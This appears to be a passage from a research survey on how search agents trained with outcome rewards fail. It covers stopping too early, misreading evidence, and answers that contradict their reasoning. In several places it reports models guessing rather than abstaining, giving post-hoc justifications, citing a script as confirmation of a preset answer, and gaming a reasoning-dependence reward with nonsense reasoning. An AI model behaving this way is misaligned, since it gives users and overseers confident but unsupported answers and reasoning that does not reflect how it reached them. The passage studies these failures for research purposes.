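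Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by changing a trained model's decisions about when to stop searching. During training, their method sends the model messages to stop when recent results have added little, or to continue when they have been useful but the model still isn't confident in the correct answer. The method gradually phases out these messages, so the finished model decides without them. Forcing the finished model to search once more after it had decided to answer lowered exact match from 0.533 to 0.518 on Natural Questions and from 0.402 to 0.381 on HotpotQA. Removing its last search lowered the scores much more, to 0.401 and 0.294. For this model, the last search was usually worth making and another one was slightly harmful, although being forced to continue may itself have disrupted its reasoning.

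They also examined 200 HotpotQA failures by hand. Leaving out the messages about when to stop or continue mainly increased failures from insufficient retrieval, as one would expect. Their accuracy figures for a model trained without any control are less reliable. Each of the seven scores matches one reported elsewhere in the paper for one of two Search-R1 models, and the paper gives their average as 0.303 when it is 0.289. The figures may not come from a separate experiment.

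Stopping with incomplete evidence can be sensible. *KARL* (2026) describes a search model that sometimes answered before checking every condition in a question. GLM 4.5 Air tried to verify all five conditions of one question and used up its 200 steps without answering. The KARL model also searched longer than it needed to in one trajectory, running more than ten further searches after finding the correct answer at step 7.

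### Whether models notice what is missing

Yu and colleagues argue that these failures come mainly from the model's inability to recognise that its information is inadequate and to work out what it still needs, rather than from a lack of retrieval ability. The Checkers trajectory fits this description, since the model had no information about Nixon's death and didn't seem to recognise the gap. Their method, Eval-RAR, makes the model follow every search with a written evaluation that either cites the text that answers the question or specifies what is missing.

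However, Yu and colleagues' reward doesn't test the claim. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if the reference answer appears in the model's evaluations, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation that correctly identified Nixon's date of death as the missing fact would earn nothing by itself. They also don't report how often the evaluations were right about what was missing.

The results give the claim only modest support. With a three-billion-parameter base model, the full method averaged 0.413, compared with 0.360 when the model still wrote evaluations but was not rewarded for them. The equivalent Search-R1 model, which writes no evaluations, scored 0.312. This suggests that writing evaluations helps somewhat, but the Search-R1 score comes from an earlier paper, so other details of training may differ. AutoRefine, a method that condenses the retrieved documents after each search and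 rewards the result, scored 0.405. If summarising what the model has found works almost as well, recognising what is missing may not be crucial.

A more direct test is whether a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* deleted the primary evidence for a set of questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 steps of Search-R1's training, that share fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

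The reward explains this drop well. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also describes the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A guess with a probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ on average, while declining to answer earns nothing, so even a wild guess is better. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. This explains why models answer when the collection lacks the fact, but not why some stop searching too early, since another search raises the expected reward whenever it makes a right answer more likely.

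Training may not have destroyed an ability to notice missing evidence, though. Every model in the EchoSpec tests declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model's 47% was probably mostly general caution. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that models are bad at recognising gaps, but suggests they were bad at it before any outcome reward.

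A model may identify a gap in its evidence but fail to fill it. In the Blandus case, He and colleagues' model named the missing fact and then searched for something else.

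## Reasoning wrongly from sufficient evidence

In He and colleagues' study, the model answered about a quarter of the questions in each set wrongly even though it had sufficient evidence. Their two labels for faulty reasoning each cover several different mistakes.

The simplest error of this kind is misreading a passage. In *Effective and Transparent RAG*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model ten passages and asked which party the secretary of commerce and housing under the 42nd governor of Kansas belonged to. One passage identified the governor as Joan Finney. Another said that Bob Knight, the Republican mayor of Wichita, had been secretary of commerce and housing under Finney, a Democrat. The model wrote that the passages didn't give the secretary's party, then answered "Democratic". A second model, trained with extra rewards, correctly answered "Republican", but on the faulty reasoning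 that Knight must be a Republican because a Democrat had appointed him.

A model can also merge two things with similar names. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, describe a question about who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The correct answer is Paddy Doherty, who won in 2011, when the programme moved to Channel 5 . The 2001 series ran on the BBC and Channel 4. A ReSearch model found a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in March 2001, wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again, and answered Jack Dee. Shao and colleagues treat this answer as correct and criticise the model for ignoring conclusive evidence. I think the model was right to check which series the question meant, but it then answered as if there were only one. If its passages never mentioned the 2011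 series, retrieval was also insufficient.

A model makes a wrong comparison when it has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them at the end, as He and colleagues' model did with the two film directors' birth years.

A model makes a planning error when it splits the question into the wrong sub-questions. *Erase to Improve* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked who holds legislative power in the city where Chopin grew up. The model planned to first find the city where Chopin was born. The retrieved passages said that he was born in the village of Żelazowa Wola and grew up in Warsaw, and the model noted only the village. (The printed trajectory seems to have two intermediate answers swapped, but the plan and the note are clear.) A wrong sub-question usually leads to missing evidence, but here the passages happened to cover both places, so the evidence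 for the first step was sufficient.

Finally, a model can let remembered facts override the text. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a passage about a boy whose mother paid $15 for a ticket to a popular new superhero film. In the passage, regular screenings cost $10 to $12 and special releases cost $13 to $16. The model wrote that cinema tickets generally cost $12 to $14, a range that is not in the passage, and concluded that $15 was unreasonable.

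### Whether the fault lies in planning or in reading and inference

Erasable reinforcement learning, a training method from An and colleagues, gives some idea of which stage goes wrong most often. They trained on MuSiQue questions, using reference answers to the sub-questions and annotated evidence. In each round, the model writes an observation about the latest passages, a short sub-answer, and the next query. The training software scores the sub-answer and the search against these references. If a score is too low, the software deletes the faulty part and the model rewrites it.

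There are three kinds of erasure. Sub-answer erasure removes the observation and the sub-answer, search erasure removes only the query, and plan erasure restarts the whole attempt when the first search finds too little. An and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with one kind of erasure switched off at a time and got the following F1 scores.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
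|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three erasures | 56.4 | 51.3 | 37.1 | 65.6 |
| No plan erasure | 54.5 | 49.6 | 35.9 | 63.4 |
| No search erasure | 53.3 | 48.5 | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| No sub-answer erasure | 50.9 | 46.3 | 33.5 | 59.2 |

Removing sub-answer erasure lowered scores the most on every dataset, and removing plan erasure lowered them the least. (This comparison uses the paper's table, which differs from some of the losses quoted in its text.) Adding each type of erasure on its own to a three-billion-parameter model produced the same ranking. The model's HotpotQA score rose from 41.8 to 45.1 with plan erasure, 46.8 with search erasure and 48.9 with sub-answer erasure.

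This suggests that reading and inference cause more trouble than planning, but the stages aren't cleanly separated. A sub-answer can be wrong because the needed passage was missing, and the software checks only what the first search returned, not the plan itself. Plan erasure also acts only in the first round, so it has fewer chances to help. Sub-answer erasure can't distinguish misreading from bad inference because it checks only the resulting sub-answer.

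The method also left most errors of every kind uncorrected. An and colleagues report that it corrected 9.6% of reasoning errors, 6.5% of retrieval failures and 2.0% of errors in splitting the question, but they don't explain how they counted these. The full method still did much better than training on the final answer alone, which gave F1 scores of 47.5 (PPO) and 46.2 (GRPO) on HotpotQA. But that gap doesn't measure the effect of erasure alone, because the full method also rewarded good searches and correct sub-answers.

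### SeekBench

Shao and colleagues' benchmark, SeekBench, scores the individual steps of a trajectory. Three experts independently labelled 190 trajectories, containing more than 1,800 steps, over three rounds. They started with twelve kinds of label and dropped or merged those they agreed on poorly, which left eight. Their final agreement was 0.811 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss's kappa, corrects for chance. GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed with the experts' at 0.731, so the team used the model to label the 28,493 trajectories in the main experiment.

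The benchmark measures three things:

- **Reasoning quality:** the share of reasoning steps that are grounded, meaning that retrieved text supports every factual claim in the step. Shao and colleagues compute this share for each trajectory and then average.
- **Evidence recovery:** the share of trajectories that have reached good evidence, or a correct answer, by a given turn.
- **Calibration:** how closely the model follows the rule of answering when its evidence is good and not otherwise.

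Recovery and calibration depend on an evidence state $E$, which gives each search result one point for being clear and one for being sufficient. Good evidence has $E = 2$. The calibration error of a trajectory is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E=k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer}\mid E=k) - \pi^*(k)\bigr|$$

where $\pi^*(k)$ is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise.

Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, and four models trained by reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch, ASearcher and DeepResearcher. ASearcher was built for long searches, and DeepResearcher was trained on real web pages. They tested the models on seven question sets, excluding questions that were ambiguous or that models could answer without searching.

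| Model | F1 | Grounded steps when evidence was good | Answered without ever having good evidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 0.64 | 63.1% | 0.329 |
| Untrained, with examples | 36.0 | 0.64 | 51.1% | 0.317 |
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 0.55 | 34.3% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 0.14 | 22.6% | 0.319 |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 0.47–0.51 | 40.6% | 0.305 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 0.47–0.51 | 46.1% | 0.309 |

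Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves a model's answers but not its reasoning from evidence. Across all steps, whether or not the evidence was sufficient, the untrained model given examples had the highest reasoning quality (0.27), and Search-R1 scored 0.08.

These scores partly reflect the kinds of sentences a model writes. Under the judge's instructions, a step is ungrounded if it states a plan without making a factual claim. "I need to find her birthplace" therefore fails, however sensible it is, and every model scored below 0.2 on planning steps overall. A model that writes many short plans and few summaries will score poorly on reasoning quality even if it reads its passages well.

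Search-R1 seems to be such a model. When it did summarise or combine what it had found, 63% of those steps were grounded, compared with 56% for ASearcher. Its overall score of 0.08 is possible only if such steps were rare, at most about one in eight. When the evidence was good, only ASearcher and ReSearch, both trained models, scored above 0.5 on planning steps, so they did better than the untrained model on that kind of step.

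The evidence state is also flawed, because the judge decides whether a search result answers the search query, not the original question. On the perfume question, a passage naming Britney Spears would count as good evidence after the first search, and under the calibration rule the model should then answer, before it has looked for her birthplace. This mismatch may be why the trained models were right only 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, though that was still far above the 8.4% without supporting evidence. It also makes the small differences in calibration error hard to interpret.

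The share of answers given without good evidence fell from 63.1% for the untrained model to an average of 35.3% for the trained ones, which is a large enough drop to take more seriously. But the drop is hard to reconcile with the 76.5% that DoGBench cites from the same paper. Shao and colleagues use that figure for trained models that answered before reaching good evidence, which ought to be the same failure, and they don't explain the difference.

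Among the trained models, ASearcher was the best at recovering from poor evidence and DeepResearcher was the worst. Refining a query or following up on it helped models recover, but repeating it hardly helped.

Of the models compared, Search-R1 had the lowest rate of answering without good evidence and the highest accuracy when it answered with good evidence. It was also the best at answering from evidence that other models had collected. However, it was overly cautious, giving no answer in 18.7% of trajectories despite having good evidence, compared with less than 5% for every other model.

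### Models given identical passages

When models do their own searching, it's hard to tell whether one reads better or found better passages. In May 2025, Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same 10 or 20 paragraphs for each question. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives exact-match scores without the paragraphs and then with them.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
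|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.8 → 48.4 | 22.2 → 33.4 | 4.0 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8 → 58.2 | 22.0 → 65.2 | 3.0 → 33.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 51.0 → 65.6 | 53.0 → 70.2 | 29.2 → 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 → 61.8 | 45.4 → 72.1 | 20.2 → 55.9 |

Ren and colleagues summarise the gap between models of about seven billion parameters and the two strong reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, as 15–35%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap ranges from 13 to 39 percentage points, depending on the question set and which strong model it is compared with.

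Part of this gap comes from the larger models having more facts stored in their weights, rather than from how they use evidence. On HotpotQA, o1 led Qwen2.5 by 32 points without any passages and by only 17 with them. The MuSiQue results are better evidence of a difference in reasoning, because adding the passages widened o1's lead from 25 points to 37.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because stronger models have replaced o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Even in this test, the newer Qwen3-8B had closed most of the gap on 2Wiki, though not on MuSiQue.

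Newer results suggest that small models still fail to use some of the evidence they retrieve. *R2-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts retrieval as successful if the passages contain the reference answer. It counts reasoning as successful if the model also copies the answer into its notes and gives a final answer that shares some words with the reference. The paper's three-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on retrieval and 43.3% on reasoning. If every reasoning success followed a retrieval success, the model failed to use about a quarter of the answers it found.

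Going by the relative gains that Zhang and colleagues report, AutoRefine found the answer about 54% of the time and used it about 40% of the time. Their own method used the same proportion of the answers it found. So on average it improved results mainly by finding more answers, though it also used a slightly larger share of them on the multi-hop sets. Each model did its own searching, so these results can't be used to update the comparison with o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

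### The same model before and after training

Few studies test a model on the same evidence before and after outcome training, but most of these show that the training improved the model's use of evidence.

Ren and colleagues trained a model on fixed passages using GRPO, with rewards only for the answer and the format. They don't name the starting model for this baseline, but it was presumably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy, as scored by an LLM judge, rose from 66.0% to 73.2% on HotpotQA, from 41.2% to 72.0% on 2Wiki, and from 30.6% to 42.0% on MuSiQue. The model never searched, so better searching can't explain these gains.

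Some of the gain may have come from familiarity, because the training questions came from the same question sets. The trained model also reasoned in writing before it answered, while the untrained one answered directly. But written reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Ren and colleagues instead taught the model to reason by imitating examples, it scored 59.9%, 62.2% and 17.4%, worse than the untrained model on two of the three sets.

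For another comparison in SeekBench, Shao and colleagues gave each trained model the untrained model's finished trajectories, with all the evidence and reasoning, and asked for a new answer without further searching.

| Model giving the new answer | Gain in F1 over the untrained model's own answers | Total lead over the untrained model when each did its own searching |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 3.50 | 5.8 |
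| ReSearch | 2.99 | 4.8 |
| DeepResearcher | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| ASearcher | 0.93 | 6.3 |

When given the evidence that the untrained model had retrieved, all four trained models answered more accurately than it did. This better use of evidence accounts for about 60% of Search-R1's and ReSearch's total lead over the untrained model, but only 15% of ASearcher's, so most of ASearcher's advantage probably came from searching better. In all four models, the use of evidence improved less than overall accuracy.

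These gains suggest that the untrained model reasoned poorly, because it had collected evidence that it then failed to use. Shao and colleagues also suggest this reading in their appendix, although their main text interprets the gains as a sign that accuracy scores underestimate the model's reasoning. Nobody tested whether the untrained model would also improve by answering again from its own trajectories. But when the trained models answered from one another's trajectories, the average change was close to zero, so answering a second time probably doesn't help much by itself.

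These improvements are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that answer quality at equal coverage hardly changed, because that finding came from comparing two trained models with each other. The improvements also don't show that the written reasoning got better, because a model may become better at picking the right answer out of a passage while writing fewer sentences that the passage supports.

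Outcome training may be less helpful when the text contradicts the model's prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested this with CofCA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages altered to make them false. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored an F1 of 58.4, compared with 47.3 for the trained model ReSearch and 43.6 for R1-Searcher, also trained. Online search may explain the lower scores, because Wang and colleagues describe both trained models as online searchers. If the models searched during the test, they may have found the true facts and used those instead of the altered passages.

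A better test comes from one of Wang and colleagues' experiments in which the model had no search tool. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of reasoning that quoted the supplied text, then trained it using GRPO with rewards for answers and format. The second stage raised F1 from 47.1 to 62.6 on HotpotQA, from 61.5 to 70.6 on 2Wiki and from 33.8 to 43.9 on MuSiQue, but lowered it from 59.2 to 57.3 on the altered passages. It also lowered the score on MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about single long documents, from 42.2 to 37.7. The MultiFieldQA loss may be due more to answer length than to reading, since it disappeared when training also included questions with longer answers.

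The score on the altered passages fell by two points, which is too small a change to show that outcome training teaches a model to rely on its memory over the text. But multi-hop scores rose by 9 to 16 points in the same training run. A plausible reason the altered-passage score didn't also rise is that the text and the model's memory usually agree on ordinary training questions, so an answer from memory gets the same reward as one from the passage.

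## Answers that contradict the reasoning before them

A model's answer can fail to follow from its reasoning in two ways. The reasoning may be sound but the answer wrong, as when He and colleagues' model worked out that Nolan was born before Anguiano and then answered Anguiano. Or the answer may be right although the reasoning doesn't support it. On the perfume question, a model might answer "McComb, Mississippi" after concluding that Britney Spears was born in Kentwood, Louisiana, or without having written anything about her birthplace.

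An outcome reward penalises everything that led to the Anguiano answer, including the sound reasoning, and reinforces everything that led to the McComb answer. The 5.7% figure from He and colleagues covers only sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, because they labelled only wrong answers. There is no comparable count for right answers. The Think-Answer scores from Zhou and colleagues include right answers, but they also fall when the last block of reasoning reaches no conclusion.

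Right answers with bad reasoning should be most common where it is easy to be right by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared whether models' answers were correct with whether their reasoning was valid. In mathematics the two almost always agreed, because there are so many possible answers that invalid reasoning rarely produces the right one. They agreed much less often when models had to judge which of two responses was better. Some search questions, such as where a person was born, have thousands of possible answers, while others, such as which of two directors died first, have only two.

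Outcome training may even make mismatches more common. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) found that it made models more accurate at answering questions about video, but often made their answers less consistent with their reasoning. The two agreed only 57.9% of the time. According to *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), a model trained on multiple-choice questions may learn which options tend to be right, or which words go with right options, and then ignore its reasoning. Search models don't usually choose from a list of options, so the effect may be weaker for them.

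### Four possible mechanisms

The model may make a mistake when it copies its conclusion into the answer field. Both men's names appeared just before the Anguiano answer, and there is always some probability that the model outputs the wrong one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve search. Qwen3-4B had to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14 today and gave a reason, but then answered "LATER".

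In another series, the same model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later payment when it rose to $925. Its written argument favoured taking the money today both times. The one-dollar gap isn't surprising, because the experimenters were narrowing in on the amount at which the answer switched. But the argument hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the switch, which may have been caused by chance or by the amount itself.

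If it was the amount, this is closer to another mechanism, post-hoc reasoning. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to read several candidate solutions and give a final answer. The models' reasoning quickly shrank, often to a copy of the placeholder text in the prompt, and models trained without any reasoning did only slightly worse. A search model that has just retrieved a passage stating the answer can likewise take its answer from text it has already read.

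Pressure to give short answers could also make an answer disagree with its reasoning. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 with different rewards. Early in training, the mean answer length was 2.42 under exact match and 2.85 under F1, presumably in words or tokens. Answers that short have no room for qualifications, so a tentative conclusion becomes a flat statement. But this can't explain the Anguiano answer, because "Dennis E. Nolan" is just as short, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether shorter answers contradict the reasoning more often.

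Finally, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the model wrote 300 tokens of queries and reasoning and five tokens of answer in the invented attempt that found both facts and then answered "Britney Spears". More than 98% of the penalty then falls on text that was right. To estimate how often reasoning and answers differ in this way, *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) sampled four answers after each piece of reasoning and calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and each answer. The two had opposite signs about 25% of the time. However, the tasks were object detection and trajectory prediction, where answers are positions and vary from one sample to the next. Four answers written after "Nolan was born first" would presumably vary much less.

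The shared advantage doesn't cause the slip. At most, it makes training slow to remove it, and averaging over many attempts should help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers a proof of this. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning. The average advantages are then roughly

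$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training favours correct reasoning on average. This is Liu and colleagues' grounding gap again, with sound reasoning in place of retrieved evidence. The gap is smaller on questions with two possible answers, because $\beta$ might be around one half.

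The theorem gives good reason to expect outcome rewards to improve reasoning in many cases. But it concerns only whether the reasoning is correct, not whether the answer came from it. If a clear passage led to both correct reasoning and a right answer, $\alpha$ would exceed $\beta$ even if the model never used its reasoning to answer.

### A recent case from multimodal search

ByteDance's *Pistis Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a family of models that search with both text and images. In one failure, the model had to say whether an artwork in a picture and Marcel Duchamp's *Bicycle Wheel* are both installation art. The reference answer is yes. An image search correctly identified the artwork as Daniel Spoerri's *Cage d'oiseau*. The model reasoned that both works might count as installation art in a broad sense, but that readymades (ordinary objects presented as art) are strictly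 distinct from installations. It then answered no, saying that Spoerri's work is a collage and *Bicycle Wheel* is installation art.

ByteDance says this reasoning contains a correct judgement that the final answer contradicts. That is slightly too strong, at least for the abridged reasoning in the report, which raises the correct judgement as a possibility and then qualifies it. The qualification even points towards "no". The grounds for the answer contradict the reasoning more clearly. *Bicycle Wheel* is a readymade, so by the model's own strict distinction it isn't an installation, yet the answer says it is.

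The models' training also makes this an imperfect test of outcome rewards. The two models have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the report doesn't specify which one failed here. Both first learned by imitation from about 3.2 million questions and answers, including search trajectories. The larger model was then trained with reinforcement learning alone. The smaller one alternated five steps of reinforcement learning with five steps of distillation, in which it learned to match the larger model's word probabilities. After 100 steps, it switched to reinforcement learning alone.

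For search questions, a judge model scored the final answer, and a separate check rewarded correct format. Every token in a response shared one advantage, except that useless steps such as repeated or malformed tool calls got no positive credit. Apart from format, then, training mostly rewarded the final answer, and no part of the reward depended on whether that answer followed from the reasoning. ByteDance suggests rewarding this consistency in future. The case shows that such contradictions aren't confined to the three-billion-parameter models of 2025, but ByteDance gives no figure for how common they are.

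Another Pistis failure looks more like a case where the model chose its answer in advance. The model had to count the objects on a chart that were preferred by more than 90% of people in at least one category. It judged by eye that there were three, wrote a script that set a variable to 3 and printed it, and cited the output as confirmation. The correct answer was zero. The script contributed nothing to the answer, but the model's earlier estimate was also written reasoning and may well have determined it.

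### Testing whether an answer depends on its reasoning

Researchers can't tell which mechanism was at work just by reading a trajectory, so they change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and others have replaced it entirely.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used replacement to test models that manage files under a rule against moving locked ones. The experimenters made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked, let the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Its action therefore followed the reasoning almost every time, against the facts in its own prompt.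 In a similar test of Qwen3.5-9B, the two counts were both 41.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a thought that contradicts it, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the new answer with the old one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and concludes that reasoning affects answers but models don't report this effect.

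The choice of test matters because the tests measure different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning short shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A search model might not need its reasoning, because the answer is in the passage, but still follow false reasoning if given it.

Experiments can also easily remove too little of the reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) deleted the concluding paragraphs from the reasoning of three game-playing models, and their moves changed in at most 2.1% of turns. The earlier paragraphs had already evaluated the possible moves, so this result didn't mean that the reasoning was irrelevant. After further deletions, the study concluded that the reasoning did drive the choice of move.

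Removing all of the reasoning can exaggerate how much its content affects the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Without any reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. Restoring the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, which suggests that the content also had a modest effect.

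### What outcome training did to the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, which appeared in April 2026, Yu and colleagues used truncation to compare models before and after outcome training. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), takes a finished attempt and cuts the reasoning after each token in turn. At each cut, it records the probability $p_k$ that the model would give the same final answer if it had to answer at once, and compares this with the probability $p_T$ after all $T$ tokens of reasoning:

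$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr)$$

Here Bernoulli($p$) means giving that answer with probability $p$ and any other answer with probability $1-p$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer with probability 0.05 at some cut and 0.95 at the end, the divergence is about 0.71 bits. If the probability at the cut is already 0.90, the divergence is only about 0.007 bits.

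CIR can be low even when the reasoning was useful. If a model works out its answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, CIR can't exceed about a tenth of its maximum, even if the answer depended entirely on that first tenth.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get an answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the model's final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow what remains, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if it gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. (By this formula, finding no answer both times would also score 1. They presumably exclude that case, since they report that vague reasoning scores near zero.)

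SR doesn't compare the verifier's answer with the model's, so it wouldn't detect a mismatch. If the reasoning clearly concluded that Nolan was born first, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, would output "Nolan" both times and SR would be 1, regardless of the model's own answer.

#### The experiments

Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems. The tasks included small sudokus, matrix manipulation, letter counting, geometry and family relationships. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama with 3 billion. The researchers trained them on each task with GRPO, using 20,000 examples and eight attempts per question. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

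Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. In one extreme case, a model's reasoning on a number puzzle was reduced to "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt.

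To find out whether the reasoning had helped the models learn, the researchers trained new models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about five points more accurate than the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. This is strong evidence that the low scores identify tasks where the model didn't need to reason in writing.

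The results don't support a general claim that outcome rewards make reasoning irrelevant. CIR held steady or rose on 21 of the 40 tasks. On the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. On those tasks, the model may write reasoning that a reader can follow but that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

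Higher scores don't guarantee sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues present a trained model's solution to a mathematics problem as an example of clearer, more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and calculates an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Its area is also 4.5, so the wrong working would receive full marks under an outcome reward.

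#### The remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote worked solutions for them. The smaller model learned to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not their final answers. The approximate scores after the later outcome training were as follows.

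| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 0.3 with no examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. The reward was the same throughout, so it can't have been the only cause of the earlier low scores, which also depended on the starting model's behavior.

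The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the results with a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

However, a model can earn a reward for making its answer depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning is nonsense. One task was to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model rewarded for CIR filled two lists with arbitrary-looking numbers such as 992 and 210, and answered 557. An answer may depend on reasoning like this even though the reasoning can't justify it.

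### How far this applies to search

None of these tasks involves retrieval, because the question contains everything the model needs. A search model has to find its evidence first, and its written reasoning may help it choose the right queries. Of the 40 tasks, the one most like a search model's work is probably family relationships, where the model combines stated facts, much as a search model does after its last search.

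The measures would also need changes. If you cut a trajectory before a query, you lose the passages that query retrieved, so CIR would mix the effect of the reasoning with that of the evidence. SR would penalise good reasoning. For example, if the model writes that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and you delete "McComb, Mississippi", the answer can't be recovered from the remaining text.

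No published test seems to truncate, alter or replace the reasoning of a search model trained with outcome rewards and check whether its answer changes. The nearest studies change the evidence instead. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one retrieved document and replays the search from that point. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) inserts empty, irrelevant, false or outdated results at chosen steps, mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) removes the documents a model cited, or keeps only those, after a single round of retrieval. These studies can show that an answer depends on a document, but not that it depends on what the model wrote about the document.

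*Agent-Omit* (2026) removes an agent's thoughts, one turn at a time, and measures the effect on accuracy and length. But when an important thought was missing, the agent wrote a replacement. The comparison therefore shows how useful a thought was for the task, not whether a particular answer came from it.

The most relevant evidence on search models comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained Search-R1 with two prompts. One kept the usual instruction to reason between think tags, and the other replaced it with an instruction to use the search results directly. Without the instruction to reason, average exact match rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the seven-billion-parameter model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the three-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved on HotpotQA (0.361 to 0.427) but did slightly worse on 2Wiki (0.386 to 0.360) and MuSiQue (0.163 to 0.156).

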